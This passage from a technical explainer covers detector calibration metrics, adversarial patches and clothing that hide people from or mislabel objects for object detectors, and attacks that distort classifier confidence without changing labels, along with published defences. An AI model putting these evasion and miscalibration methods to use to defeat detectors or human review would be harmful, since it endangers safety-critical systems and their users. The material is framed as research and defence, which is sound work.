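where w is the weight that training gives to background, typically 0.1. With w = 1 the best score would simply be P. With w = 0.1, it is 0.09 for a P of 0.01, 0.53 for a P of 0.1 and 0.91 for a P of 0.5. A slot that gets the object one time in ten should thus report it with a score of 53%. This is the same kind of distortion as in the original YOLO, where Redmon and colleagues halved the weight of background. The neat split into one calibrated prediction and many suppressed ones holds only when P is close to 1 for one slot and close to 0 for the rest.

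Park and colleagues argue that this is the usual situation, and their measurements on COCO support this. They tested UP-DETR, Deformable DETR, Cal-DETR and DINO, using the hand-drawn boxes to match one prediction to each object. The scores of the matched predictions covered the whole range, while those of the unmatched ones clustered near zero. Yet many of the unmatched boxes fitted a real object well. Training doesn't penalise the box of an unmatched slot, but a slot that might occasionally be matched to the object will have a lower loss when that happens if its box is already good rather than random.

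The measurements support the claim about suppression more directly than the claim about calibration. The derivation uses cross-entropy, but Deformable DETR trains with focal loss, which pulls even the best possible score away from the true probability. Kuzucu and colleagues also found large calibration errors in UP-DETR and Deformable DETR.

Identifying the primary prediction with certainty requires the hand-drawn boxes, which a detector in use doesn't have. A high score strongly suggests a primary prediction, but a low score is ambiguous. "Person 8%" could be a primary prediction on a billboard picture of a person, where the detector is rightly unsure, or a suppressed duplicate on a pedestrian who is plainly there. Park and colleagues warn that a self-driving car could misjudge the danger if it took the duplicate's low score at face value. The same pedestrian should also have a high-scoring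 box, so the risk of this mistake is greatest for software that considers each box in isolation.

### Object-level calibration error

Because the primary predictions are hidden, Park and colleagues argue that evaluators should test a detector together with the rule that selects its final list. Their measure, object-level calibration error (OCE), averages over real objects instead of detections. The calculation for one object is:

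1. Find all the reported boxes that overlap the object by at least a set IoU.
2. Average their scores for each class.
3. Subtract each average from 1 for the true class and from 0 for every other class, then square the differences and add them up. (This is the Brier score.)
4. If no reported box overlaps the object, count the error as 1.

OCE combines the results for IoU thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75.

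Suppose three boxes overlap a pedestrian, with person scores of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.03 and zero for everything else. If the detector reports only the first, the error is (1 − 0.90)² = 0.01. If it reports all three, the average score is 0.33 and the error is 0.67² = 0.45. If it reports none, the error is 1. OCE therefore penalises both leftover duplicates and missed objects, whereas D-ECE ignores missed objects.

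The best operating threshold depends on the metric. Park and colleagues tried thresholds from 0 to 1. Average precision was best near 0, where the detector reports almost everything, and D-ECE was best near 1, where it reports almost nothing. OCE was lowest at about 0.3 for most of the detectors and about 0.5 for UP-DETR, so the usual practice of measuring calibration above 0.3 is reasonable for some detection transformers but not all. LRP, the detection error that Kuzucu and colleagues use to set thresholds, also gave sensible thresholds between the two extremes, though it ignores how large the scores are.

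To check that OCE measures calibration, the researchers compared it with D-ECE on six detectors: the four transformers, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3. They used only the predictions matched to real objects. The correlation between the two measures was 0.79 on COCO, 0.97 on Cityscapes and 0.99 on Foggy Cityscapes. Six detectors are few for a correlation, and the test leaves out false detections on background.

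OCE also leaves out boxes that overlap no real object. A detector that found every pedestrian with a score of 1.0, and also reported 100 nonexistent pedestrians at 1.0 on empty road, would have an OCE of zero. Its D-ECE would be above zero because D-ECE counts the false detections. OCE is useful for deciding how many of a transformer's overlapping predictions to keep, but it can't show whether "person 93%" is right 93% of the time.

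Park and colleagues also found a use for the suppressed scores. When a detector is unsure about an image, the primary scores fall and the secondary ones tend to rise. They therefore took the average score of the reported predictions and subtracted a multiple of the average score of the rejected ones. They then compared the result with the average precision on each image, where a correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear match:

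| Estimate of how well the detector did on an image | COCO | Foggy Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 100 highest scores | −0.62 to −0.58 | −0.27 to −0.23 |
| Average of the scores above 0.3 | 0.46 to 0.54 | 0.20 to 0.26 |
| Reported minus rejected, threshold chosen by OCE | 0.59 to 0.66 | 0.28 to 0.35 |

The ranges cover the four transformers. In the first row, a higher average score went with worse detection, likely because most of the 100 predictions are secondary ones, whose scores tend to rise when the detection is uncertain. Crowding may also contribute, since an image with many objects has more high scores among its top 100 and is often harder. In fog, even the best of the three estimates was only a weak guide to detection quality.

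### Replacing suppression with calibrated scores

A duplicate is a false detection by definition, so a calibrated score for it would be close to zero. If every score accounted for duplication, the operating threshold could remove the extra boxes and NMS would be unnecessary. Gilg and colleagues tested this idea.

For each candidate box, IoU-aware calibration finds the higher-scoring box of the same class that overlaps it most. A function fitted to labelled images then uses the candidate's score and that overlap to estimate the chance that the candidate is correct. Nobody has to choose an overlap limit, and the software can process all the boxes at once instead of one at a time.

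The researchers removed NMS from Faster R-CNN and fitted the function on 60% of COCO's validation images, then tested it on the other 40%. They repeated this for ten random splits. For NMS and soft-NMS, they picked the best settings using all the validation images, which gave those methods a slight advantage.

| Processing after the network | Average precision | D-ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|
| no NMS, scores corrected without using overlap | 13.6 | 0.11 |
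| NMS, scores not corrected | 40.8 | 7.82 |
| NMS, then scores corrected | 40.8 | 0.22 |
| soft-NMS, then scores corrected | 41.3 | 0.23 |
| IoU-aware calibration, no NMS | 41.4 | 0.03 |

Across seven detectors on a separate COCO test set, the method's average precision was between 0.2 points below and 0.4 points above that of the best NMS alternative. This is strong evidence that overlap-aware scores can replace NMS.

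The improvement in calibration is harder to judge because, without NMS, the list contains many more duplicates, and their near-zero scores are easy to get right. These boxes lower D-ECE just as the dummy detections did in Oksuz, Joy and Dokania's experiment. In the first row of the table, D-ECE is only 0.11 even though the list has so many duplicates that its average precision is 13.6. A fairer comparison would measure only the detections above each method's operating threshold.

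The fitted function reduced scores less than soft-NMS did at high overlaps, especially for boxes that started with a high score, so a confident box close to another confident box marks a separate object more often than the soft-NMS formula implies. Using only the largest overlap also worked better than combining the overlaps with all higher-scoring boxes, which gave an average precision of 40.5.

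IoU-aware calibration barely changed DETR's average precision, which was 40.5 with no processing and 40.6 with either this method or NMS. This is expected if DETR's training has already suppressed nearly all the duplicates.

IoU-aware calibration depends on the images used to fit it. Gilg and colleagues warn that its scores can become too high or too low when conditions change, and that it may perform worse in scenes much more crowded than those images. A second box that heavily overlaps the first is usually a duplicate on a quiet street, but in a packed station it is more often another person.

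## Patterns designed to win the top score

An adversarial patch is a printed or displayed pattern computed to make a vision model give a wrong output. It can be on a sticker, a poster or a shirt. In an object detector, the patch changes the confidence scores, and the detector's ordinary selection steps then produce a wrong label, a missing box or a box around nothing.

### Relabelling, hiding and inventing objects

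Suppose a detector with sigmoid scores gives a box around a person a score of 0.62 for "person" and 0.20 for "zebra". The person then puts on a patterned sweater that raises the "zebra" score to 0.66 and leaves the "person" score unchanged.

| Selection rule | Plain sweater | Patterned sweater |
|---|---|---|
| report only the top class | person 62% | zebra 66% |
| report every class above 0.25 | person 62% | zebra 66% and person 62% |

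The pattern works only under the first rule, where software keeps one label per box. The person score is as high as before, but the software discards it. Under the second rule, a program that counts people still counts this person, although it may also report a zebra.

Even under the first rule, relabelling a single box may not be enough, because another box on the same person might score 0.60 for person and 0.55 for zebra. The user still sees "person 60%" if NMS runs separately within each class. If NMS runs across classes, a higher-scoring zebra box deletes the person box, so the pattern needs to relabel only one box.

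With softmax, raising one class's score lowers the others. Suppose the box starts with 0.62 for person, 0.20 for zebra and 0.18 for everything else, and the pattern raises only the raw output for zebra, until the zebra score is 0.66. The other classes then share the remaining 0.34 in their old proportions, which leaves person with 0.34 × 0.62 / 0.80 = 0.26. The detector would keep the person label at a threshold of 0.25 but delete it at 0.30.

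A pattern can also hide a person without raising the score of any other class. In a detector with objectness, a confidence of 0.62 might be the product of an objectness of 0.90 and a class probability of 0.69. If the pattern cuts objectness to 0.30, the confidence falls to 0.21, below the usual threshold of 0.25. The scores for all other classes shrink by the same factor, so no wrong label appears. Guesmi, Bilasco and colleagues (2023) write in *AdvART* that in YOLO detectors of this type, lowering objectness stops the detector from reporting the object, while lowering the class probability makes it report a person as something else, such as a dog.

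Reporting every class above the threshold doesn't help against a pattern that hides a person, because no class scores above it. A lower threshold might let the detector find the person again, but it usually also produces more false detections.

A pattern can also make the detector report an object that isn't there. *APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty et al., 2019) gives the example of a patch on the road that a self-driving car's detector reports as a car, so the vehicle brakes or swerves for no visible reason. The selection rule offers little protection if the nonexistent object scores as high as a real one.

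NMS itself can be a target. It compares boxes in pairs, so its work can grow with the square of the number of boxes. With 50 boxes above the threshold, it makes at most 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 comparisons. If a pattern lifted all 8,400 candidates on YOLO26's dense path above the threshold, the maximum would be about 35 million. Such an attack aims to delay the result, which could matter in a car that has to brake in time. It could also crowd out real objects. The detector keeps at most 300 boxes, so 300 false boxes with scores of 0.70 would displace a real person's box with a score of 0.62. A detector that skips NMS avoids this source of delay but may still limit the number of boxes.

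### The toaster sticker, DPatch and APRICOT

The best-known patch was made for image classifiers. In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it, and a classifier labelled the picture "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put the patch, a printed sticker, on the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence.

Brown and colleagues think the sticker exploits the way people train classifiers. A training photograph may show several things but has only one label, so the network learns to pick out the most prominent item. The sticker is more prominent to the network than any real object, including a toaster. In tests on random photographs, pasting in the sticker was much more effective than pasting in a picture of a real toaster.

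The researchers expected a detector to label the sticker as a toaster and leave the other objects alone. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *DPATCH*, tried the toaster patch on Faster R-CNN and found that in their example it had no effect, and the detector still recognised everything in the scene. A classifier assigns one label to the whole picture, but Faster R-CNN evaluates about 20,000 regions by their count, and a patch that gets the top score in one region doesn't automatically affect the rest.

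Liu and colleagues therefore designed a patch specifically for detectors, a square 20 or 40 pixels wide that they placed in a corner of each test image. One version targeted the class "tv". On four example images, Faster R-CNN reported a tv in the corner with a score of at least 0.997 and missed everything else. Faster R-CNN's average precision over 20 classes fell from 75.1 to about 1, and a similar patch reduced YOLO's from 65.7 to about 2.

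This patch makes the detector report one object that isn't there and miss all the real ones. It didn't cover the objects the detector missed, so it must have changed how the network processed the rest of the picture. Liu and colleagues inserted their patches directly into image files, but a printed patch also has to work despite changes caused by the printer, the camera, the lighting and the viewing angle.

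Braunegg and colleagues, at the research organisation MITRE, tested how much of the effect remains when patches are printed and photographed. They printed 60 patches, each intended to make one of three detectors report an object such as an apple, a person or a suitcase. Twenty volunteers took 1,011 phone pictures of the patches in public places. The table shows how often a patch caused a detection in the detector it was made for.

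| Detector | Intended class, pasted into image | Intended class, photographed | Any class, pasted into image | Any class, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 89% | 43% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 70% | 20% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 78% | 29% |

Part of the drop comes from size, since the pasted patches filled 5% to 25% of the image, while the photographed ones usually filled about 2%. In the nine photographs where a patch made for Faster R-CNN filled 10% to 20% of the image, it produced the intended class every time. Nine photographs are too few for a reliable rate, but they suggest that a large printed patch can still be effective.

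The patches caused some detection much more often than they caused the intended one. The detectors often reported round patches as umbrellas, frisbees or doughnuts and square ones as televisions, handbags or books. They also reported patches of both shapes as kites, which Braunegg and colleagues attribute to the patches' bright colours.

Among detections with confidence above 0.30, those caused by a patch had a similar distribution of scores to the rest. Raising the threshold to remove the false objects would therefore also remove a similar share of the other detections.

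Braunegg and colleagues found a more useful signal by running the last part of a detector repeatedly with random parts switched off. The class predictions on patches tended to vary more between runs than those on ordinary objects. This difference helped pick out the 273 detections caused by patches among 4,428, although ordinary mistakes and unusual-looking objects make the separation less clear. A score of 0.80 that changes easily is more suspicious than a stable 0.80, but a user who sees only the final percentage can't tell which one it is.

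### Clothing that claims to hide its wearer

Clothing is harder to turn into a patch than flat card, because fabric folds and moves. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, accounted for this when designing a T-shirt to evade YOLOv2. The shirt evaded the detector 74% of the time in digital tests and 57% of the time in physical ones, compared with 18% in physical tests for the best earlier method.

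Cap_able, an Italian fashion company, sells knitwear with patterns that contain animal-like shapes. Dezeen's *Cap_able blocks facial recognition software with knitted clothing* quotes the company as saying that YOLO doesn't recognise the wearers as people but "instead identifies dogs, zebras, or giraffes within the fabric." If the boxes are on the fabric, the detector misses the wearer and also reports an animal that isn't there. This differs slightly from the relabelling in the worked example, where the zebra label was on the box around the whole person.

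According to Cone Magazine's *Opacity Is a Right*, Cap_able's own six-person team tests the clothes with YOLO. In Business Insider's *A $400 sweater tricks facial-recognition cameras into thinking you're a zebra*, co-founder Federica Busani says that at least 60% of people who wore the clothes during testing were not detected as humans. Neither article gives the version of YOLO, the threshold or the number of wearers, any of which could change the result. No outside group appears to have published a test of the claim.

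Cap_able and much of the press coverage present the clothes as protection against face recognition, which is a different task from person detection. A person detector detects human figures and draws a box around each one. A face recognition system finds a face and compares it with stored faces to identify the person. Cap_able told Business Insider that labelling the wearer as an animal often stops face recognition from starting. That could work if the system runs a person detector first and examines only the people it finds, but a system that detects faces directly in the image does not need the person box.

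Biometric Update's *Designers take on facial recognition with adversarial fashion* reports an outside test in which NtechLab, which develops face recognition software, detected every face in Cap_able's own video. NtechLab has a commercial interest in that outcome, and it didn't test whether YOLO labels the wearers as people. But the result is evidence against the broader claim that the clothes defeat face recognition.

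The German artist Simon Weckert makes a narrower claim for a shirt called Digital Camouflage. The shirt is a response to a trial of AI-supported police cameras that began in August 2026 at Kottbusser Tor, a square in Berlin. In *Digital Camouflage*, Weckert (2026) says that the pattern was developed and tested against YOLO-based detection and that results depend on the model, distance, angle and lighting. He makes no claim about any government system. He told Dezeen's *Simon Weckert creates Digital Camouflage shirt to avoid AI video surveillance* that development continued until the detector's confidence in a person collapsed. The shirt is therefore meant to hide the wearer, whereas Cap_able's patterns are also meant to make the detector report an animal.

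In 404 Media's *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, the reporter describes standing in front of Weckert's camera and seeing a green box marked "PERSON" around himself on the screen. The box disappeared when he held the shirt in front of himself and came back when he took it away. This confirms that the demonstration works, but Weckert supplied the camera and the detector, and it is easier to fool a detector with a shirt held flat towards the camera than with one worn on a moving body.

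It isn't known how the Berlin cameras would respond to the shirt. According to MWN Lifestyle's *Artist's 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Can Fool AI Cameras* (2026), the trial aims to recognise dangerous situations and behaviour and doesn't use face recognition. The shirt might interfere if the software must detect a person before analysing their behaviour. Weckert writes that the city is keeping the manufacturer secret and that nobody outside can test the system.

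### Tests on moving people

The closest thing to an independent test of Weckert's shirt is a test of clothing based on the same method. Weckert trained the pattern with open-source code from *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (2022). Its method, AdvTexture, repeats a pattern across the whole garment so that part of it faces the camera from most angles. In *AdvSerial* (2026), Huang, Ren and colleagues compared clothing based on AdvTexture with their own design and others. They filmed people from cameras 3 metres up indoors and 5 metres up outdoors, and ran the small version of YOLOv5 with a confidence threshold of 0.5. The table shows how often YOLOv5 detected the person.

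| Clothing | Standing | Running | Walking | Swinging arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| NatPatch, a natural-looking pattern | 75% | 83% | 85% | 89% |
| AdvTexture | 8% | 49% | 53% | 61% |
| AdvSerial | 9% | 16% | 36% | 29% |

AdvTexture hid a standing person almost all the time but a walking one only about half the time. Huang and colleagues suggest that moving limbs cover parts of the pattern and expose more of the body's ordinary features. Weckert's shirt uses a different pattern from the one they tested and covers only the upper body, so these figures don't measure its performance.

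The choice of threshold also affects these success rates. In another set of 525 photographs, AdvSerial reduced the average person score from 0.84 to 0.39. Huang and colleagues counted a score below 0.5 as a success, which gave a success rate of about 75% (392 photographs). But the average of 0.39 is well above 0.25, the default threshold in Ultralytics' software, so the pattern would probably have hidden fewer people at that setting.

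A detector on a surveillance camera also gets many chances to find the same person. If it detects a walking person in 36% of frames, the chance of missing them in ten consecutive frames would be about 1% (0.64^10) if frames were independent. They aren't, because a pose or angle that hides someone in one frame is likely to do so in the next. Huang and colleagues designed their pattern to produce long runs of misses. In simulated video from a street junction, the longest run of misses had a median of about 11 frames and a maximum of about 29.

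Runs like these can disrupt software that tracks people from frame to frame. The longest gap grew from 10 frames to 74 for DeepSort, a tracker that relies on a detector. It grew only from 6 to 8 for SiamRPN++, which follows a visual template of the person and doesn't need new detections. *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing* (2025), another study that Weckert cites, also designs garments to work throughout a video and finds that manufactured versions remain effective under real movement and lighting.

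### Distance, angle and light

Test results differ on the effect of distance. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) photographed 30 kinds of printed patch with a phone at distances of up to 9 metres. As the distance increased, the patches became less effective and average precision for people rose from 60% to 85%. In tests at up to 30 metres by Huang and colleagues, Faster R-CNN and a DETR-type detector failed more often at medium and long range than close up.

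As the person moves farther away, the camera captures less of the pattern's detail, which weakens the attack, but also less of the person, which makes them harder to detect. A small patch may lose its effect before the person becomes hard to detect, while a pattern that covers the whole body can stay effective at greater distances. This may explain why the studies disagree, though they also used different patterns and detectors.

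The results for angle are more consistent. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports that, over 20 trials at each combination of distance and angle, success was highest when the patch faced the camera and lower but still acceptable at 30 degrees to either side. Zheng and colleagues likewise found that defences did worst within 30 degrees of head-on. Covering more of the body helps, but the pattern can still fail from some angles. The success of Huang and colleagues' clothing against YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 dropped almost to zero in a few views from behind.

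Even so, the outcome of a single test can be hard to predict. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) reports erratic performance in tests with cut-out figures and suggests that lighting and losses in the imaging process affected the results.

Lighting can affect a pattern and the detector separately. Zheng and colleagues found that patches worked less well in brighter light. In simulated street scenes, the detector missed 35% of people wearing Huang and colleagues' patterned clothing on a sunny day and 67% on a clear night. But it also missed more people in ordinary clothing at night, 31% compared with 6% in sunshine. The pattern therefore increased the miss rate by 29 percentage points by day and 36 at night, a difference of 7 points, compared with 32 between the raw miss rates.

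Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero (2020), in *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples*, show why such a baseline matters. They fixed small printed patches to a clear plastic sheet between a camera and a green vase, and ran YOLOv2 on 500 frames in each of 20 arrangements. They varied the light bulb, the patch's position and the distance between the sheet and the vase, and also tried a plain square of white paper.

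In one arrangement, changing only the bulb reversed the result. With the best of the three patches in place, YOLOv2 found the vase in 20 of 500 frames under a halogen bulb and in all 500 under an LED. On average, the three patches lowered the detection rate by 54, 42 and 14 percentage points. Blank white paper lowered it by 24 points, more than the weakest patch did. At the longer distances, any patch hides much of the vase from the camera, so some of the apparent success may be ordinary obstruction.

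Again, the confidence scores of the remaining detections did not reveal the patch's effect. In one arrangement without a patch, YOLOv2 found the vase in all 500 frames, with an average confidence of 0.872. With the best patch, it found the vase in only 27 frames, but its average confidence in those was 0.870.

### Patterns made for a different detector

A pattern usually works best on the detector it was designed for, but the owner of a surveillance system may not say which detector it uses. Huang and colleagues tested patterns made for YOLOv2 (released in 2016) on the smallest versions of three newer YOLO detectors. The table shows the share of people each detector missed.

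| Pattern | YOLOv2 | YOLOv8 | YOLOv10 | YOLOv12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch | 53% | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| AdvTexture | 40% | 3% | 5% | 3% |
| NatPatch | 69% | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| AdvReal | 54% | 17% | 14% | 7% |
| AdvSerial | 90% | 36% | 33% | 8% |

Most patterns that often hid people from YOLOv2 had little effect on the newer detectors. Even AdvSerial, the strongest on all four detectors, made YOLOv12 miss only 8% of people. A plain white patch made YOLOv2 miss 17%, so some of YOLOv2's misses were due to simple obstruction or the detector's weakness rather than the pattern.

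These figures suggest that a garment that works in a demonstration on one version of YOLO may fail on another. They don't show that YOLOv12 is safe, because nobody had designed the patterns for it, and a pattern made for it might do much better. Guesmi and colleagues found the same limitation with a pattern made for YOLOv4-tiny. Printed on a T-shirt, it hid one wearer from that detector in 72% of pictures. In digital tests, where 100% would mean that the pattern had no effect, it cut average precision to 9% on YOLOv4-tiny but only to between 47% and 61% on three related models.

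In Huang and colleagues' tests, YOLOv8, which uses NMS, missed slightly more people than YOLOv10 did. This result gives little support to their suggestion that the pattern works especially well on YOLOv10 because that detector skips NMS and has no surplus candidate boxes to fall back on.

### Defences

Many defences search the image for a suspicious region and blank it out before the detector runs. Others train the detector on attacked images. Zheng and colleagues compared 11 defences on 94,000 images, using 13 types of attack and 11 detectors. Patches that hide people reduced average precision for the person class to about 31%, but each of the three best defences raised it to about 76%.

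Defences that work well on stored images may not work well with a camera. One of the three best defences took about 30 seconds per image, far too slow for live video. It also did worse than many others in physical tests because it sometimes misidentified people as patches. Even when it found and removed a patch, it could also remove part of the person and cause a wrong result.

Two natural-looking patches in the comparison left average precision at 71% and 73%, so they did much less harm than three more conspicuous ones, which left it between 34% and 44%. But most of the defences hardly improved the results for the natural-looking patches, probably because these differed from the patches that the defences' designers had used. Zheng and colleagues retrained three defences on a more varied collection of patches and gained an average of 15 percentage points. The improvement extended to two types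 of patch that weren't in the collection.

A harder test is an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the defence and designs the pattern to get past it. Zheng and colleagues found that adaptive attacks could get past several of the defences, but some held up fairly well. *PBCAT* (2025), which proposes a way to train detectors to resist patches and other physical patterns, reports that defences that don't retrain the detector can be vulnerable to adaptive attacks.

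In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested nine defences on Faster R-CNN with two people wearing patterned shirts and trousers. Clothes designed to fool the undefended detector hid their wearers in 96% of images. The best defence, a detector trained to resist small disturbances in the image, cut that to 5%. The researchers then designed a second set of clothes to beat several defences, and it hid its wearers in at least 65% of images against each of the nine. One of the three best defences in Zheng and colleagues' comparison had no effect on the success of either set. That comparison used separate patches, while patterned clothing covers most of the body and may leave no distinct patch to find.

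A camera operator can also use methods that don't depend on recognising the pattern. Huang and colleagues recommend cameras with overlapping views, so that a person missed by one camera may be visible to another from an angle where the pattern works less well. They also suggest combining evidence over longer stretches of video. Reading the person score instead of the winning label may be enough to counter relabelling.

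## Inputs that change the confidence but not the label

Researchers have built attacks on image classifiers that change the confidence but not the label. For example, a photograph of a stop sign still gets the label "stop sign", but with a confidence of 51% instead of 98%. These attacks make small changes to the pixel values of an image file and don't need a visible pattern in the scene, unlike the attacks in the previous section, which make a detector report the wrong thing or nothing at all.

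### More confidence in wrong answers than in right ones

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, described an attack that reverses the order of a classifier's confidence scores. For each image, the method works as follows:

1. Calculate whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the confidence.
2. Nudge every pixel to lower the confidence if the label is right, or to raise it if the label is wrong.
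3. If the nudge changes the label, halve its size and try again, up to 15 times.

An attack that changes the confidence but not the label only has to move an image closer to the boundary between two labels or further from it. It can therefore alter the image less than an ordinary attack, which has to push the image across the boundary.

Galil and El-Yaniv tested the attack on ResNet-50, a common classifier, with photographs from the ImageNet collection. Accuracy was 76.01% before and after. They also measured the error rate among the most confident predictions, averaged over every possible cut-off. This average rose from 7.0% to 55.5%, although no pixel changed by more than 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. The maximum at that accuracy is about 58%, which would occur if every wrong answer had higher confidence than every right one. When the attackers had no access to the network's internals and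 computed the pixel changes using ten other networks of the same design, the average still reached 43.7%.

The attack also worked against more elaborate confidence estimates. It raised the error rate from 6.4% to 27.9% when the outputs of five networks were averaged. In one test of SelectiveNet, a design that learns when to withhold an answer, it raised the error rate on the answers given from 0.67% to 8.29%.

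The attacker has to know which answers are right, though another accurate model could supply a good guess. Some goals don't require knowing or guessing the right answers. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) gives the example of an attacker with no medical knowledge who raises the uncertainty on all of a clinic's patient data.

### Four calibration attacks

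Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, studied four attacks of this type, all of which keep the predicted label:

| Attack | Confidence in right answers | Confidence in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| underconfidence | lowered | lowered |
| overconfidence | raised | raised |
| maximum miscalibration | lowered | raised |
| random confidence | moved towards a random value | moved towards a random value |

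Maximum miscalibration is the worst case. Ideally for the attacker, every wrong answer gets a confidence of 100% and every right answer gets the lowest confidence that still keeps its label. With K classes whose scores add up to 1, the highest score can't be below 1/K. If the classifier's accuracy is q, the calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) has two parts:

- a share q of the answers is always right but has a confidence of 1/K, a gap of 1 − 1/K;
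- a share 1 − q is always wrong but has a confidence of 1, a gap of 1.

The total is

q × (1 − 1/K) + (1 − q) × 1 = 1 − q/K

For a classifier with 100 classes and an accuracy of 0.9, changing the confidence but not the labels can raise the calibration error to 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 = 0.991, where the maximum is 1. High accuracy gives almost no protection, since even a classifier that is always right could have an error of 0.99.

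Classifiers can in practice give a correct label with very low confidence. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) shows an altered picture of a Samoyed dog that a classifier still labels correctly, with 2.3% confidence. The remaining 97.7% must be spread over at least 43 other classes, because otherwise one of them would have scored higher than the correct class.

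### What the attacks achieved

Obadinma and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 and ViT, a transformer-based classifier, using 500 test images from each of three datasets: CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes), Caltech-101 (objects in 101 classes) and a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. Their main method doesn't need access to the model's internals. It changes a random square of pixels, runs the model on the changed image, and keeps the change if the confidence moved in the intended direction and the label stayed the same. No pixel could change by more than 0.05, and the attack stopped after 1,000 attempts. The table shows the results for ResNet-50, whose accuracy was 88.1% on CIFAR-100 and 97.2% on the traffic signs.

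| Attack | Calibration error, CIFAR-100 | Calibration error, traffic signs | Average confidence, traffic signs | Median queries, traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.052 | 0.019 | 98.0% | – |
| underconfidence | 0.540 | 0.396 | 59.1% | 103 |
| overconfidence | 0.124 | 0.029 | 99.8% | 1 |
| maximum miscalibration | 0.606 | 0.419 | 59.7% | 102 |
| random confidence | 0.558 | 0.399 | 59.9% | 105 |

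The overconfidence attack did little because nearly all the answers were right and already had scores near 100%. It would do more damage to a less accurate classifier. ViT was at least as vulnerable as ResNet-50 on the traffic signs, where the maximum miscalibration attack raised ViT's calibration error from 0.040 to 0.519.

These errors are well below the theoretical maximum of about 0.99. Obadinma and colleagues attribute the gap to the limited number of attempts. Their method also stops once the top two classes are within one percentage point of each other, which can happen when both are near 50%. If every right answer on CIFAR-100 ended at 50% confidence and every wrong one at 100%, the error would be 0.56, close to the measured 0.606.

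Lowering confidence was much easier than raising it. For traffic signs that ResNet-50 classified with about 90% confidence, the median attack needed 8 queries to lower confidence by ten percentage points and 63 to raise it by ten. For ViT, the medians were 13 and 180.

An attacker who can't query the target model has a harder task. Images altered to make ViT underconfident raised ResNet-50's error on CIFAR-100 from 0.051 to only 0.104, or to 0.196 when the attacker used ViT's internal details to make them.

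### Why accuracy tests miss the problem

These attacks don't change the predicted labels, so they don't affect accuracy. In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) raised the calibration error of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 3.7 to 47.2 percentage points without changing any predicted labels.

An operator who tracked average confidence would notice a fall from 98% to 59%. But if the attacker altered only ten images in every thousand, the average would drop by about 0.4 points, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Monitoring calibration also gives an attacker a new target. Emde and colleagues point out that someone could drive up the measured calibration error just to make the operator take a working model out of service.

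Tools for detecting altered images are less reliable here too. Obadinma and colleagues tested three, including SpectralDefense, on traffic signs. With a query-based attack method, SpectralDefense separated ordinary attack images from clean ones with an AUROC of 99.1%. With the same method, the AUROC fell to 83.0% for underconfidence images and to 50.4%, no better than guessing, for overconfidence images. When the attacker used the model's internal details instead, AUROCs were about 95% or more.

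Changing only the confidence can harm later steps that rely on it. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 images, 970 of them correctly, and sends any answer with a confidence below 80% to a person for review. Without an attack, reviewers might receive 40 images, including 20 of the 30 errors. If a maximum miscalibration attack succeeded on every image, they would receive all 970 correct answers and none of the errors. Accuracy before review would be 97% in both cases.

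Automatic labelling, which uses a model's confident answers to train another model, would fail in the opposite way. With the same 80% cut-off, the new training set would normally have 960 images, 10 of them mislabelled. After the attack, it would have 30 images, all mislabelled.

A change in the camera's confidence can alter the decision of a system that combines sensors, even if the camera's label stays the same. Suppose a camera gives a 90% chance that a person is ahead and a laser scanner gives 30%. If the two are independent and both outcomes were equally likely beforehand, the combined chance is 79%. If an attack lowers the camera's figure to 55%, the camera still favours "person", but the combined chance falls to 34%.

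These three examples come from reasoning, not measurement. Obadinma and colleagues measured the errors in the scores and left the effects on later steps to other research. They warn that underconfidence attacks could overwhelm human reviewers, and that a car might fail to brake for a stop sign if its classifier is confidently wrong.

### Defences and guarantees

Obadinma and colleagues tested a range of defences against maximum miscalibration. The table shows ResNet-50's calibration error under attack for some of them.

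| Defence | CIFAR-100 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.606 | 0.419 |
| temperature scaling | 0.643 | 0.396 |
| training on calibration attacks | 0.504 | 0.324 |
| training on ordinary attacks | 0.431 | 0.160 |
| AAA | 0.225 | 0.071 |
| compression scaling | 0.218 | 0.097 |

Temperature scaling, a standard correction that the next section explains, improves scores on clean images but hardly helped here. Training on ordinary attack images worked better, though it cut accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 88% to 79%. Three other networks with strong general defences already had errors of 0.14 to 0.19 without an attack, and 0.21 to 0.25 under one.

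AAA slightly alters the model's scores so that an attacker who relies on them searches in the wrong direction. This helps less against an attacker who has a copy of the model. Obadinma and colleagues' compression scaling moves low scores into a narrow range of high ones, on the assumption that the classifier is usually right. On traffic signs, giving every image a score of 97% would do even better, so the method's result there is weak evidence that it can restore the difference between right and wrong answers.

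Training on attack images also helped on ImageNet. The strongest of four attacks that Emde and colleagues tried raised the calibration error of a network trained this way from 9.0 to 13.5 points, compared with the rise from 3.7 to 47.2 for the ordinary network. However, this training increased the calibration error on unaltered images.

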